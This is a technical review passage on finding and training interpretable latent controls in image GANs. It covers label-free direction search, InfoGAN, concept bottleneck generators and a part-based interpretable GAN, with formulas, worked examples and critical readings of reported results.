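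People judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better than GANSpace did in 59% of comparisons. SeFa also found directions for hair style and brightness, which InterFaceGAN couldn't find without suitable predictors.

In another study, ten people judged the top 50 directions from different groups of layers. For the later layers of a street-scene generator, the paper's caption lists 15 directions as causing an obvious change and 36 as meaningful. These labels are probably swapped, because a direction without an obvious effect can hardly be meaningful. If so, people could recognise a meaning in only 15 of the 36 directions with obvious effects.

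### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, rank directions by how easy they are to distinguish. Their method leaves the generator unchanged and trains two other things together: a matrix N whose K columns are candidate directions, and a network R called the reconstructor. Each training step works as follows:

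1. Draw a random latent vector z, a direction number k and a signed step size ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate one image from z and another from z plus ε times direction k.
3. Show both images to R, which guesses the direction number and the step size.
4. Adjust both R and the directions to make the guesses more accurate.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\min_{N,R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\left[L_{cl}(k, \hat{k}) + \lambda L_r(\varepsilon, \hat{\varepsilon})\right]$$

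where the hats mark R's guesses, L_cl penalises wrong direction numbers, L_r penalises errors in the step size, and λ is 0.25. If two directions both change hair colour and background, R will often confuse them. Training therefore pushes them towards different effects. Without the second term, some directions turned every image into the same picture, which is easy to recognise but useless for editing.

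Unlike PCA, the method doesn't require the directions to be at right angles. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) gives this as the reason for choosing it. Voynov and Babenko did impose right angles for two of their four generators, because this gave more varied or interesting results.

They asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision to judge the directions. A direction counted as interpretable if it had a consistent effect on ten images and changed a single, easily described factor. The average shares of interpretable directions were:

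| Images | Random directions | Single latent numbers | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet objects | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Training helps a lot with the digits and anime faces but hardly at all with the other two. In BigGAN, the ImageNet generator, single latent numbers are already almost as interpretable as the learned directions. Directions that are easy to distinguish need not be interpretable. On the anime faces, a reconstructor identified random directions with 85% accuracy, but the judges found none of them interpretable.

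One of BigGAN's learned directions turns the background white and leaves the main object in place. Voynov and Babenko used it to make outlines of objects automatically, then trained a segmentation network on them. On real photographs, the network's mean error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was competitive with methods that use the same amount of supervision. This is better evidence than a few attractive examples, because the direction had to work on many images to produce useful training data.

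### Single channels in StyleSpace

Moving along a direction usually changes many numbers at once. Wu and colleagues instead look for attributes that a single StyleSpace channel controls. StyleSpace's high disentanglement score was a reason to expect many such attributes.

They also measured how accurately each space predicts the attributes. The scores were 0.99 for StyleSpace, 0.97 for W and 0.72 for the random input. W therefore contains almost as much information about the attributes as StyleSpace, but it spreads each attribute over more numbers. This doesn't count against directions in W, which combine many numbers anyway.

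To find channels with a local effect, the researchers compute how strongly each part of the image would respond to a small change in a channel. They compare the resulting map with the regions that a segmentation network marks as hair, mouth and so on. They keep a channel if the same region matches best in most of 1,000 images and at least twice as often as any other region. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 feature-map channels (31%) passed, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. The bedroom generator makes much smaller images, so the type of scene may not be the only reason for the difference.

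A second search starts from an attribute and needs only 10 to 30 example images. For each channel u, the researchers measure how far the examples lie from the average generated image, in standard deviations. They then divide the size of the mean difference by the spread among the examples:

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

Suppose a channel averages 2 standard deviations above normal in grey-haired faces, with a spread of 0.5. Its score is the mean difference divided by the spread, or 2/0.5 = 4. A second channel with a mean difference of 0.3 and a spread of 1 scores 0.3, so the first is the better candidate for grey hair.

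To check the ranking, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each of 26 attributes and inspected the top 30 channels by hand. They found a single-channel control for 16 attributes, and for 14 of these the top-ranked channel controlled the attribute. The other ten attributes, such as "young" and "chubby", had no clean single-channel control. This may be due as much to the breadth of the words as to the generator, since looking young involves skin, hair and face shape together.

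Another test compared single channels with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace. Each method was used to change an attribute by the same amount, and the test measured how much the scores for other attributes moved. Changing gender, grey hair or lipstick through single channels caused the smallest side effects at every strength tested. The test included only attributes for which all three methods had found a control, so it doesn't cover attributes like "young".

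### Someone has to name the directions

A label-free method returns a list of unnamed vectors, so people decide after the search which directions to keep and what to call them. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface in which a person moves sliders and types in names, and Shen and Zhou built a similar one. *GANravel* (2023) introduces a tool that lets users separate attributes mixed together in their own directions, and describes an earlier tool, GANzilla, for discovering directions.

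In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) systematically collected descriptions of what different directions change. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of 365 types of scene. To avoid directions that change everything at once, they adjusted random directions to change a chosen layer's output as little as possible. They produced 1,280 directions, 20 for each of 64 latent vectors, and applied each one to images of cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. Crowdworkers wrote 5,120 descriptions of the differences between the images before and after. These contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

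Most descriptions mention several changes, such as more snow and a darker sky. To separate them, the researchers assume that a direction is roughly the sum of one direction per word. They then solve

$$\min_E \lVert XE - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert E \rVert^2$$

Each row of X marks the words in one description, and the same row of Y holds the direction that the person described. The rows of E are the unknown directions for single words. The second term keeps these directions short, which stops rare words from getting extreme values. If people wrote "snow" for many directions that had little else in common, the part those directions share becomes the snow direction. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is a simplification, because "red" means a different colour in red hair and red brick.

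In a test of the vocabulary, people saw an image and four edited versions of it, and chose the edit that matched a given word or pair of words. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New latent vectors, same type of scene | 66% |
| A different type of scene | 39% |
| Two concepts combined | 44% |

The first result is well above chance. The second is much weaker. The paper states that people recognised the concept "a majority of the time" in new scene types, but its own figures don't exceed 43% for any type. The third test was harder because two of the three wrong answers contained one of the two correct concepts.

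Recognition also varied by kind of concept. Among the most frequent words, people recognised attributes 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometric changes 47%. Nearly all of these attributes were colours or lighting. In kitchen images, everyone recognised "blue", but only 13% of answers were right for "table".

Schwettmann and colleagues also collected ten descriptions each for 600 of their own directions, 600 from GANSpace and 600 random ones, and scored how similar in meaning each direction's descriptions were. Their own directions scored 0.393, random directions 0.375 and GANSpace's 0.343. People used a richer vocabulary for GANSpace's directions than for random ones, but agreed less about what GANSpace's directions did. The test may put GANSpace at a disadvantage, because its first few components matter most and make up only a small part of the 600.

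### When one direction means different things

The drop from 66% to 39% suggests that some directions change meaning between types of scene. SeFa's equation helps explain why, since the change αAn is the same for every image only in the first step. Its effect in later layers depends on the rest of the image. Similarly, activating door units produces a door on a wall but not in the sky.

Härkönen and colleagues found that the same direction can have different effects on different images. A BigGAN direction that makes images bluer can correspond to winter in one class and night in another. In StyleGAN, a "wrinkles" direction ages adults but has no significant effect on a child's face. Other directions were more consistent. Head rotation worked on every face they tried, and zoom worked in every BigGAN class they tested.

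One response is to compute new directions for each part of the latent space. Voynov and Babenko describe an earlier method that does this at every point along a path, but they say it takes a lot of computation and usually changes several attributes together. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use regions instead of single points. They draw a ball around a sample and measure how the points inside it spread as the ball grows. Spread along real dimensions of the data grows in proportion to the radius, spread from curvature grows with the square of the radius, and spread from noise stays about the same. They use these differences to determine how many dimensions the data has locally and how large a region can be before curvature distorts it. They then cover the data with overlapping balls of that size and apply PCA inside each one.

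StyleGAN2's latent space for wild animals was estimated to have five local dimensions. Six local components represented points in that space more accurately than eight global ones. This comparison supports the claim that the latent space is curved, but it measures distances between vectors and doesn't test whether a local component has a clearer or more stable meaning for people than a global one.

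In a pilot study, 15 university students each tried to recreate the same six animal images with LatentGandr and with GANSlider. LatentGandr shows a map of regions and then grids of images that vary along the local components, while GANSlider offers one slider for each global component. Both interfaces used eight dimensions. The students reached similar accuracy with the two tools, but LatentGandr took more time and interactions. They found LatentGandr easier to start with and GANSlider easier for fine adjustments. With both tools, they found it somewhat unclear which visual features each control changed. The paper concludes that LatentGandr "outperforms" methods based on global PCA, which is true of the geometric measurements but not of the students' results.

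Naming local directions also takes more work. Ten regions with six components each would give sixty directions to name, and someone would have to check whether "older" in one region matches "older" in the next. *PolyGandr* (2026) presents an interface for this kind of checking that lets users build a direction themselves and watch how its effect changes across the latent space.

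## Training the latent code to carry meaning: InfoGAN and concept bottlenecks

Searches for directions start from a finished generator, and people then have to check and name what they find. The alternative is to change the training so that certain latent numbers must control something recognisable. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) argue for this in *InfoGAN* because a plain GAN can use its random numbers in any way that yields realistic images, even a tangled one. Their method adds a training requirement but uses no labels. Concept bottlenecks, which came to image generators later, use labels to fix in advance what each part of the code means.

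### Rewarding a code that can be read back from the image

InfoGAN splits the generator's input into noise z and a short code c, so an image is x = G(z, c). The split achieves nothing by itself, since the generator can ignore c and draw everything from z. Chen and colleagues therefore reward the mutual information between code and image, which is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code:

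$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c \mid x)$$

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the image, and H(c|x) is what remains afterwards. If the generator ignores the code, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero.

Calculating H(c|x) requires P(c|x), the true probability of each code given the image, and for a neural network there is no practical way to compute it. The researchers train another network, Q, to estimate it. For any Q, the remaining uncertainty splits into two parts:

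$$-H(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{c,x}\left[\log Q(c \mid x)\right]$$

The first part measures how far Q's estimates are from the true probabilities, and it can't be negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(c;x) \;\geq\; L_I = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c),\; x \sim G(z,c)}\left[\log Q(c \mid x)\right] + H(c)$$

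This bound is easy to estimate. One draws a code, generates an image from it, and checks how much probability Q gives to the code that one drew. The better Q becomes, the closer the bound gets to the true value. The full game is then

$$\min_{G,Q}\max_D\; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I$$

where λ sets the weight of the new term.

Suppose the code is one of ten equally likely categories, so H(c) = log 10 ≈ 2.30. If Q can do no better than chance, it gives the right category a probability of 0.1, and the bound is log 0.1 + 2.30 = 0. If Q always gives the right category a probability of 0.8, the bound is −0.22 + 2.30 = 2.08. The bound reaches 2.30 only if the category can be determined with certainty from the image.

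In the published NIPS 2016 reviews, one reviewer suggests describing InfoGAN more simply, as a GAN with an extra network that predicts part of the code from the image. This network, Q, usually shares all its convolutional layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation. Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor does a similar job for a generator that is already trained, but InfoGAN also trains the generator to make the code easier to predict.

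### Ten categories and ten digits

The clearest experiment uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues gave the generator 62 noise numbers, one code with ten equally likely categories, and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. In a test with the ten-way code, the bound quickly rose to its maximum of 2.30. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary GAN with a Q network that did not influence the generator. This GAN's images carried little information about the code, and changing the category did not alter them in a clearly meaningful way.

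In InfoGAN, changing the categorical code usually changed the digit. One continuous code made the digit lean left or right, and the other made it narrower or wider. The generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness, so the digits still looked natural. The effects continued sensibly when the researchers moved the continuous codes to −2 and 2, beyond the range used in training.

InfoGAN's training used no digit labels, but the researchers chose beforehand a code with ten categories, and a NIPS reviewer remarks that this number could be privileged knowledge in a real application. After training, they looked at the images and supplied the names "rotation" and "width". The categories also have no names or natural order, so category 4 might produce sevens. To test the code as a digit classifier, the researchers matched each category to a digit type. Its error rate was 5%, compared with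 about 90% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that the code separates digits, but matching the categories and counting the errors both required knowing the right answers. The evidence for rotation and width consists of sample images.

On other data, Chen and colleagues found codes for the pose and lighting of 3D face models, the rotation and width of chairs, and glasses, hairstyle and emotion in celebrity photographs. These results are weaker. For faces and chairs, the paper shows whichever of five runs looked most like earlier supervised results. The codes for the pose, elevation and lighting of faces also come from separate training configurations, so the experiment doesn't show that one network learned all three. Several reviewers asked for more quantitative results. One asked whether some runs produce entangled codes, and noticed that a face's identity sometimes changed with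 its pose.

InfoGAN's objective allows one code to control several factors. If a code changes the smile and the lighting together, the network Q can still recover its value perfectly from the image, so mutual information alone doesn't determine which factors the codes will represent.

### Asking for small regions and simple changes

*Where and What?* (Zhu, Xu and Tao, 2021) adds two assumptions about what people find interpretable. The first is that a factor usually affects a limited region, as a fringe affects the upper part of a face, and the second is that it causes a simple, easily recognised change.

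For the region, each latent number gets a mask that determines where it can alter the feature maps. The network learns one soft band of rows and one of columns, and their product is a soft rectangle. Averaging several rectangles gives the mask Π, and the layer's output is

$$\Gamma \odot (1 - \Pi) + \hat{\Gamma} \odot \Pi$$

where Γ is the original stack of feature maps, Γ̂ is the stack after the latent number has modified it, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. Outside the mask, this step leaves everything as it was.

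For simplicity, training uses pairs of images whose codes differ in only one number. A recognition network estimates both codes from the images. Both estimates of the number that differs have to be right, while for every other number only the average of the two estimates has to be right. Suppose a number is 0.5 in both codes and the estimates are 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is 0.5, so the penalty is zero. For the number that differs, an error of 0.2 in each estimate would give a penalty of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The generator therefore reduces the penalty most by making the effect of each number easy to recognise.

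Zhu and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a generator of simple 3D scenes in which one latent number sets the wall colour and another the floor colour. If one rotates these two axes, each new axis changes both colours, although the numbers remain statistically independent. The images then change more, by a standard measure of perceptual distance, as one moves along an axis. The total is lowest when each axis controls one colour. This suggested a label-free score, traversal perceptual length, which adds up the changes along every active latent number. Lower is better. The researchers compared versions of their model on two sets of face photographs:

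| Training | CelebA: length | CelebA: FID | FFHQ: length | FFHQ: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 10.9 | 6.0 | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| With simplicity term | 8.5 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 13.8 |
| With region masks | 9.9 | 5.9 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| With both | 8.1 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 13.5 |

The combination does not reduce image quality on CelebA, but it worsens FID on the more detailed FFHQ images. The length score also favours this method because it is based on the same assumption as the simplicity term. Synthetic scenes provide a better test because their true factors are known. On the 3D scenes, a standard score that compares the code with those factors rose from 83.7 for InfoGAN to 92.0.

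The assumption about regions doesn't always hold. On DSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, adding the masks lowered the same score from 83.5 to 81.5, though scores varied by more than that between runs. This is probably because a shape can appear anywhere in the picture, so its position isn't tied to any small region.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such general preferences aren't enough to determine a single set of concepts. A colour, for example, can be described by its red, green and blue values or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and training without labels provides no information about which description users want.

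### Fixing the meaning with labels

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced a way to choose which concepts a classifier uses. One layer has a component for each chosen concept, and training pushes each component to match human labels. The paper argues that reading concepts from an ordinary network's activations isn't enough, because a combination of neurons may predict a concept even when there is no way to change that concept alone. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) builds a concept bottleneck classifier on StyleGAN's latent codes.

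Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, put a concept bottleneck layer inside GANs and other image generators. In the GAN, the layer's output becomes the generator's input. Because the concept labels are attached to photographs, training also needs an encoder to map the photographs to latent codes.

The layer has two learned vectors for each concept, w⁺ for present and w⁻ for absent, and a small network that estimates the probability ĉ that the concept is present. It passes on a mixture:

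$$w = \hat{c}\,w^{+} + (1 - \hat{c})\,w^{-}$$

If the estimated probability of "smiling" is 0.9, the later layers receive 0.9w⁺ + 0.1w⁻. To remove the smile, a user sets the probability to 0, so the later layers receive only w⁻.

No list of concepts covers everything in a face, so the layer also has an "unknown" vector for the rest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still describes the design in terms of these known and unknown parts. Training minimises

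$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

The first term is the generator's usual objective, the second penalises probabilities that disagree with the labels, and the third pushes the unknown vector towards being perpendicular to the concept vectors. Without the third term, the unknown vector could also carry the information about smiling, so changing the probability of smiling might have little effect.

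To test control, Ismail and colleagues collected 1,000 latent vectors per concept whose images lacked the concept, switched the concept on, and counted how often a separate classifier then detected it. They call this steerability. They used CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels and CUB, a set of bird photographs, and compared their GAN with two standard designs that also use labels:

| Model | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts | Birds, 10 concepts |
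|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 8.7% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Auxiliary classifier GAN | 9.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Concept bottleneck GAN | 25.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |

The bottleneck is clearly better than the alternatives, especially with 40 concepts, but on average about three in four attempts still fail. Success also varies widely by concept. Switching on "male" worked 53.7% of the time, while switching on "mouth open" worked only 8.2% of the time.

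Adding the layer hardly changed image quality. On CelebA, StyleGAN2 had an FID of 9.0 without the layer and 9.1 with it. But image quality depended heavily on the unknown vector, the part of the layer that has no named concepts. When the researchers removed it from their GAN, the FID rose to 44.1 and steerability fell to 16.5%.

The named part isn't fully transparent either. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak between concepts, and their right-angle term only separates the known concepts from the unknown vector. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a remedy for concept bottlenecks in general. Standard training predicts a concept from its component, which ensures that the component contains the concept but doesn't keep out other information. The paper's method also predicts the component from the concept, which discourages the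 component from containing anything else.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

The 2024 method needs labelled photographs and trains the whole generator from scratch. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts a small autoencoder into an already trained generator. The encoder turns the generator's internal vector w into concept scores plus 40 unnamed numbers, and the decoder rebuilds w from them. The method trains only the autoencoder, using generated images labelled by an existing classifier. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the original image, match the classifier's labels, and produce the right change when a concept score changes.

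Kulkarni and colleagues also tried leaving the decoder out of the edit. They search for a small change δ to w that makes the encoder report the desired concepts:

$$w^{*} = w + \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon}\left[-L_c\big(E(w+\delta),\, c^{*}\big)\right]$$

E is the encoder, c* is the list of desired concepts, L_c measures the disagreement between E's output and c*, and ε limits how far any number in w can move. This search needs only a concept predictor, so they also trained a version without a decoder, called the concept controller, which takes less compute. The controller isn't a bottleneck, because the generator's computation doesn't pass through it. It steers the generator much as a supervised latent direction does, but calculates a new step for each image.

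On the eight CelebA concepts, the autoencoder reached a steerability of 47.1% without the search and 59.9% with it. On birds, it reached only 19.9% without the search, slightly below the 2024 result, and 45.1% with it. The comparison with the 2024 results is loose because Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't reproduce them with the released code. They copied the published figures instead, but scored their own images with their own classifiers and counted removed concepts as well as added ones. In their appendix, they claim consistent improvements across all concepts, but the figures there show the plain autoencoder doing worse on "male" (35.0% against 53.7%) and "wavy hair" (27.6% against 30.5%).

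For StyleGAN2 on the 256 × 256 face images of CelebA-HQ, passing images through the autoencoder raised the FID from 7.66 to 9.52, while searching for an edit left it almost unchanged at 7.67. The paper lists these figures beside the 2024 model's 9.1, but that score comes from 64 × 64 images and isn't comparable. Relative to their own baselines, the autoencoder lost more image quality than the 2024 bottleneck did.

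The paper reports 14 hours of training on one V100 graphics processor for the StyleGAN2 autoencoder and 6 hours for the controller, compared with 50 hours for the 2024 method. The 50 hours are the training time of StyleGAN2 itself, because no code was available for the bottleneck version. The newer approach therefore saves time only for someone who already has a suitable generator.

The method can also use weaker sources of labels, including CLIP, a model that matches images with text and needs only the names of the concepts. The results for StyleGAN2 faces depend strongly on this choice:

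| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Steerability | Steerability with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, concept names only | 67.3% | 20.6% | 29.2% |
| CLIP with 128 labelled images | 76.1% | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| Classifiers trained on labels | 86.0% | 40.3% | 61.7% |

The paper advertises "minimal to no concept supervision", but its best results use classifiers that other people's labels made possible.

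In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, people saw a smile in 77% of the images where the autoencoder had tried to add one, and the automatic classifier detected one in 66%. For changes from male to female, people judged the change successful in only 18% of images, and the classifier in 17%. Steerability therefore seems to reflect what people see, but it doesn't measure side effects. Kulkarni and colleagues note that an edit that adds a smile still counts as a success if it also changes the hair colour.

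Labels give each named component a known meaning, but the named components can then represent only concepts on the list. InfoGAN could find an unlisted factor, such as the width of a face, but nobody could predict what a code would represent. In the post-hoc bottleneck, the 40 unnamed numbers can still capture unlisted concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the ten images that most activated each of these numbers and recognised earrings in one set and sunglasses in another, neither of which was on their list.

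## Training each unit to draw one part: the interpretable GAN of 2022

In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) train one layer of the generator so that each unit draws the same part of a face in every image, such as the nose, while other units draw other parts. Training a post-hoc bottleneck, by contrast, doesn't require each unnamed number to represent something people can recognise. The new method uses no labels for the parts, whereas GAN Dissection needed a segmentation network to match units with objects. Li, Yao and colleagues claim that the new GAN "learns to automatically discover meaningful visual concepts without any annotations".

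The method keeps the usual contest between generator and discriminator and adds three terms to it:

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_0\Big[\sum_j P(q_j \mid F^j) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{interp}}\Big]$$

The sum over j sorts the units into groups, L_real scores their feature maps, and L_interp ties each unit to its group's region of the image. The λs weight the terms.

### Sorting units by where they are active

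Li and colleagues expect several units to draw the same concept, so they divide the layer's units into C groups and aim for one concept per group. They find the groups with a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that assumes the data form several bell-shaped clusters and estimates the centre and spread of each. Here every unit is one item to sort, and the centre μ_c of group c is a typical feature map:

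$$P(F^j) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(f_i^j;\, \mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I\big)$$

f_i^j is unit j's feature map for image i, and F^j is the collection of its maps for N images. p_c is the share of units in group c, σ_c² is the group's spread, and 𝒩 is the bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Each unit joins the group q_j that is most probable given its maps.

If all groups have the same spread and share, the most probable group is the one whose centre has the smallest total squared distance to the unit's maps. This distance splits into two parts:

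$$\sum_i \lVert f_i^j - \mu_c \rVert^2 = N\lVert m_j - \mu_c \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert f_i^j - m_j \rVert^2$$

where m_j is the unit's average map. Only the part with μ_c differs between groups, so the average map decides. Suppose a map has four positions and a unit's average map is (0, 0, 4, 0). Its squared distance is 1 from a group centred on (0, 0, 3, 0) and 25 from a group centred on (3, 0, 0, 0), so it joins the group at the third position.

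The centre μ_c is the same for every image, so the sorting works only if a part stays in roughly the same place. A generator might draw half its cars facing left and half facing right, with one unit for headlights and another for tail lights. Each unit would then be active on the left in half the images and on the right in the other half. If their active areas have the same shape and strength, both units have the same probability of belonging to each group, and the mixture model can't separate them.

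This problem doesn't arise with the study's face photographs because the creators of the two collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, cropped and rotated them to put the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place each time. The paper doesn't discuss alignment, so the claim that the method needs it is an inference from the formula. An experiment on pictures of cars or churches would test it.

### Pulling each unit towards its group

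The groups don't change the generator by themselves. To do that, Li and colleagues train a second model that gives the layer's feature maps a score:

$$g_W(f) = \sum_j \sum_c W_{jc} \cdot \big(f^j \odot \bar{f}^c\big)$$

Here f̄^c is the mean feature map of group c, and ⊙ multiplies the two maps position by position. W_jc holds one weight for each position. When unit j and group c are active in the same places, positive weights raise the score and negative weights lower it.

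The penalty L_interp sets the signs of these weights:

$$L_{\text{interp}} = -\sum_j \sum_k W_{j q_j k} + \lambda_1 \sum_j \sum_{c \neq q_j} \sum_k W_{jck}$$

where k runs over the positions. Minimising it raises a unit's weights for its own group and lowers them for all the others. All weights start at zero. With the published settings (λ₁ = 2/3, λ₃ = 0.03 at the start and a learning rate of 10), the penalty's first step alone raises the weights for a unit's own group to 0.3 and lowers the others to −0.2.

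For example, suppose a unit has the map (0, 2, 3, 0), its own group has the centre (0, 1, 2, 0), and one other group has the centre (3, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying the map by each centre, position by position, and adding the products gives 8 for its own group and 3 for the other, so the score is 0.3 × 8 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. If all the unit's activity moved to the first position, giving (5, 0, 0, 0), the score would be 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 15 = −3.

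L_interp contains only weights and no feature maps, so it can't alter the generator directly. The generator changes through L_real, which turns the score into a probability:

$$P_W(f_G(z) \mid Q) = \frac{1}{Z(W)}\exp\big(g_W(f_G(z))\big)P_0(z), \qquad L_{\text{real}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P_W(f_G(z_i) \mid Q)$$

f_G(z) stands for the layer's feature maps, Q for the division into groups and P₀ for a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors. Z(W) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is an energy-based model, meaning a model that defines probabilities through a score and leaves the constant to be estimated. To lower L_real, the generator has to produce maps with a higher score, so each unit's activity moves into its own group's region and out of the others.

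The formula for L_real, which the paper describes as a measure of realism, uses no photographs. The model learns from the generator's own feature maps, which serve as the realistic examples. Only the discriminator compares the results with real faces.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the group centre f̄^c is a mean over one image or many. If each image has its own mean, the score could follow a mouth that moves around the picture, but the sorting step still couldn't, because its centres are the same for all images.

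### Alternating the two kinds of training

Training alternates between ordinary GAN steps for realism and single steps for grouping, which update the generator and the weights W using the extra terms. The researchers run 100 ordinary steps before each grouping step for StyleGAN and 50 for BigGAN.

Updating W is difficult because Z(W) is an integral over all latent vectors, which nobody can calculate exactly. Li and colleagues estimate its effect by sampling latent vectors from the energy-based model with Langevin dynamics. This procedure moves a latent vector a little towards higher probability, adds some random noise, and repeats:

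$$z_{\tau+1} = z_\tau + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log P_W\big(f_G(z_\tau) \mid Q\big) + \delta\, U_\tau$$

δ sets the step size and U_τ is fresh Gaussian noise. The published formula omits the logarithm, probably by mistake, since the gradient of log P doesn't depend on Z(W) and the gradient of P does.

The researchers then compare the feature maps from these revised latent vectors with those from ordinary random ones. A weight for unit j and group c rises at positions where the two are more active together in the ordinary images, and falls where they are more active together in the revised ones. This keeps the energy-based model close to what the generator produces.

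The penalty L_interp dominates early in training. Its weight λ₃ shrinks from 0.03 to 0.000003 over 1,000 batches for StyleGAN and 500 for BigGAN, so the units first specialize in regions and the remaining training can improve the images.

In the published objective, the generator minimises the whole of L, including the sum of group probabilities. Taken literally, this would make its units harder to sort, so the researchers presumably hold that sum fixed while they update the generator.

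### Eleven concepts from 512 units

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained generators, a BigGAN trained on FFHQ that makes 64 × 64 images and a StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ that makes 128 × 128 images. In both, they modified a layer whose feature maps are 32 × 32. BigGAN's discriminator tends to learn faster than its generator, so they restarted the discriminator from scratch. StyleGAN's layers let some negative activations through, and the product of two negative activations would have counted as overlap, so they set negative values to zero.

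With C = 24 groups, the 512 units covered 11 visual concepts, so some groups must have ended up with the same concept. When the researchers allowed more groups, the concepts became more detailed. The level of detail therefore depends on a number that people choose in advance, much as it did with InfoGAN's ten categories for digits.

The paper's evidence that each unit represents only one concept is mainly pictures of the regions where selected units are active across several faces. These regions do look consistent, but the paper gives no criterion for when a unit represents a concept and doesn't count the units that fail. GAN Dissection did use an IoU threshold, though a lenient one.

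### Swapping mouths, eyes and chins

The numerical tests swap parts between two generated faces. To give face A the mouth of face B, the researchers replace A's feature maps for the mouth with B's from the same layer, then run the later layers to produce the image. These tests swap all the maps for a part at once, so they can show that a set of units controls the mouth but not that any single unit does.

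In a user study, ten volunteers saw an original image and an edited one, and chose which of four images had supplied the new part. The study used 200 pairs of images for each of three parts. The comparison methods were Editing in Style (2020), which finds parts by clustering StyleGAN's activations, and Feature Collaging (2018), which copies internal features from one image into another.

| Model | Mouth | Eyes | Chin |
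|---|---|---|---|
| Editing in Style | 37.9% | 34.6% | – |
| Feature Collaging | 56.0% | 45.4% | 46.4% |
| Interpretable StyleGAN | 83.6% | 63.7% | 81.67% |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 89.6% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

Both interpretable models did much better than either alternative. But guessing alone gives 25%, so the StyleGAN result of 63.7% for eyes is less impressive than it looks. If volunteers either recognised the eyes or guessed at random, they recognised them in about 52% of cases, calculated as (63.7 − 25)/75.

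The volunteers judged whether the new part had arrived, and a separate measurement tested whether the rest of the face had stayed the same. On 100 generated images, Li and colleagues drew masks around the parts by hand. They then divided the average squared colour change outside the part by the average inside it:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{\sum_u (1-m_u)(x_u - x'_u)^2 \,/\, \sum_u (1-m_u)}{\sum_u m_u (x_u - x'_u)^2 \,/\, \sum_u m_u}$$

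m_u is 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 outside, and x and x′ are the images before and after the edit. Lower values are better.

| Part | Interpretable BigGAN | Interpretable StyleGAN | Feature Collaging | Editing in Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.0296 | 0.0606 | 0.1872 | 1.3649 |
| Eyes | 0.0197 | 0.0502 | 0.1293 | 0.9745 |
| Chin | 0.0311 | 0.0163 | 0.0576 | – |

The value 0.0606 means that the average squared change per pixel outside the mouth was about 6% of the average inside it. Its square root is about 0.25, so the typical colour difference outside the mouth was about 25% of the difference inside. Because the ratio compares averages, it doesn't account for the much larger area outside the mouth. If the mouth covers 3% of the image, the total squared change outside it is 0.0606 × 97/3, or nearly twice the total inside. The edits are much more local than those of the other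 two methods, but they still alter the rest of the face slightly.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Visual Concept Generation of Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model*, used the same ratio to evaluate diffusion models and included the interpretable GAN for comparison. For the GAN, they list 0.0606 for the mouth, the same as the 2022 paper, but 0.0802 for the eyes, where the 2022 paper has 0.0502. The identical mouth value suggests that they copied at least some of the GAN's results from that paper, so their figures don't count as an independent replication.

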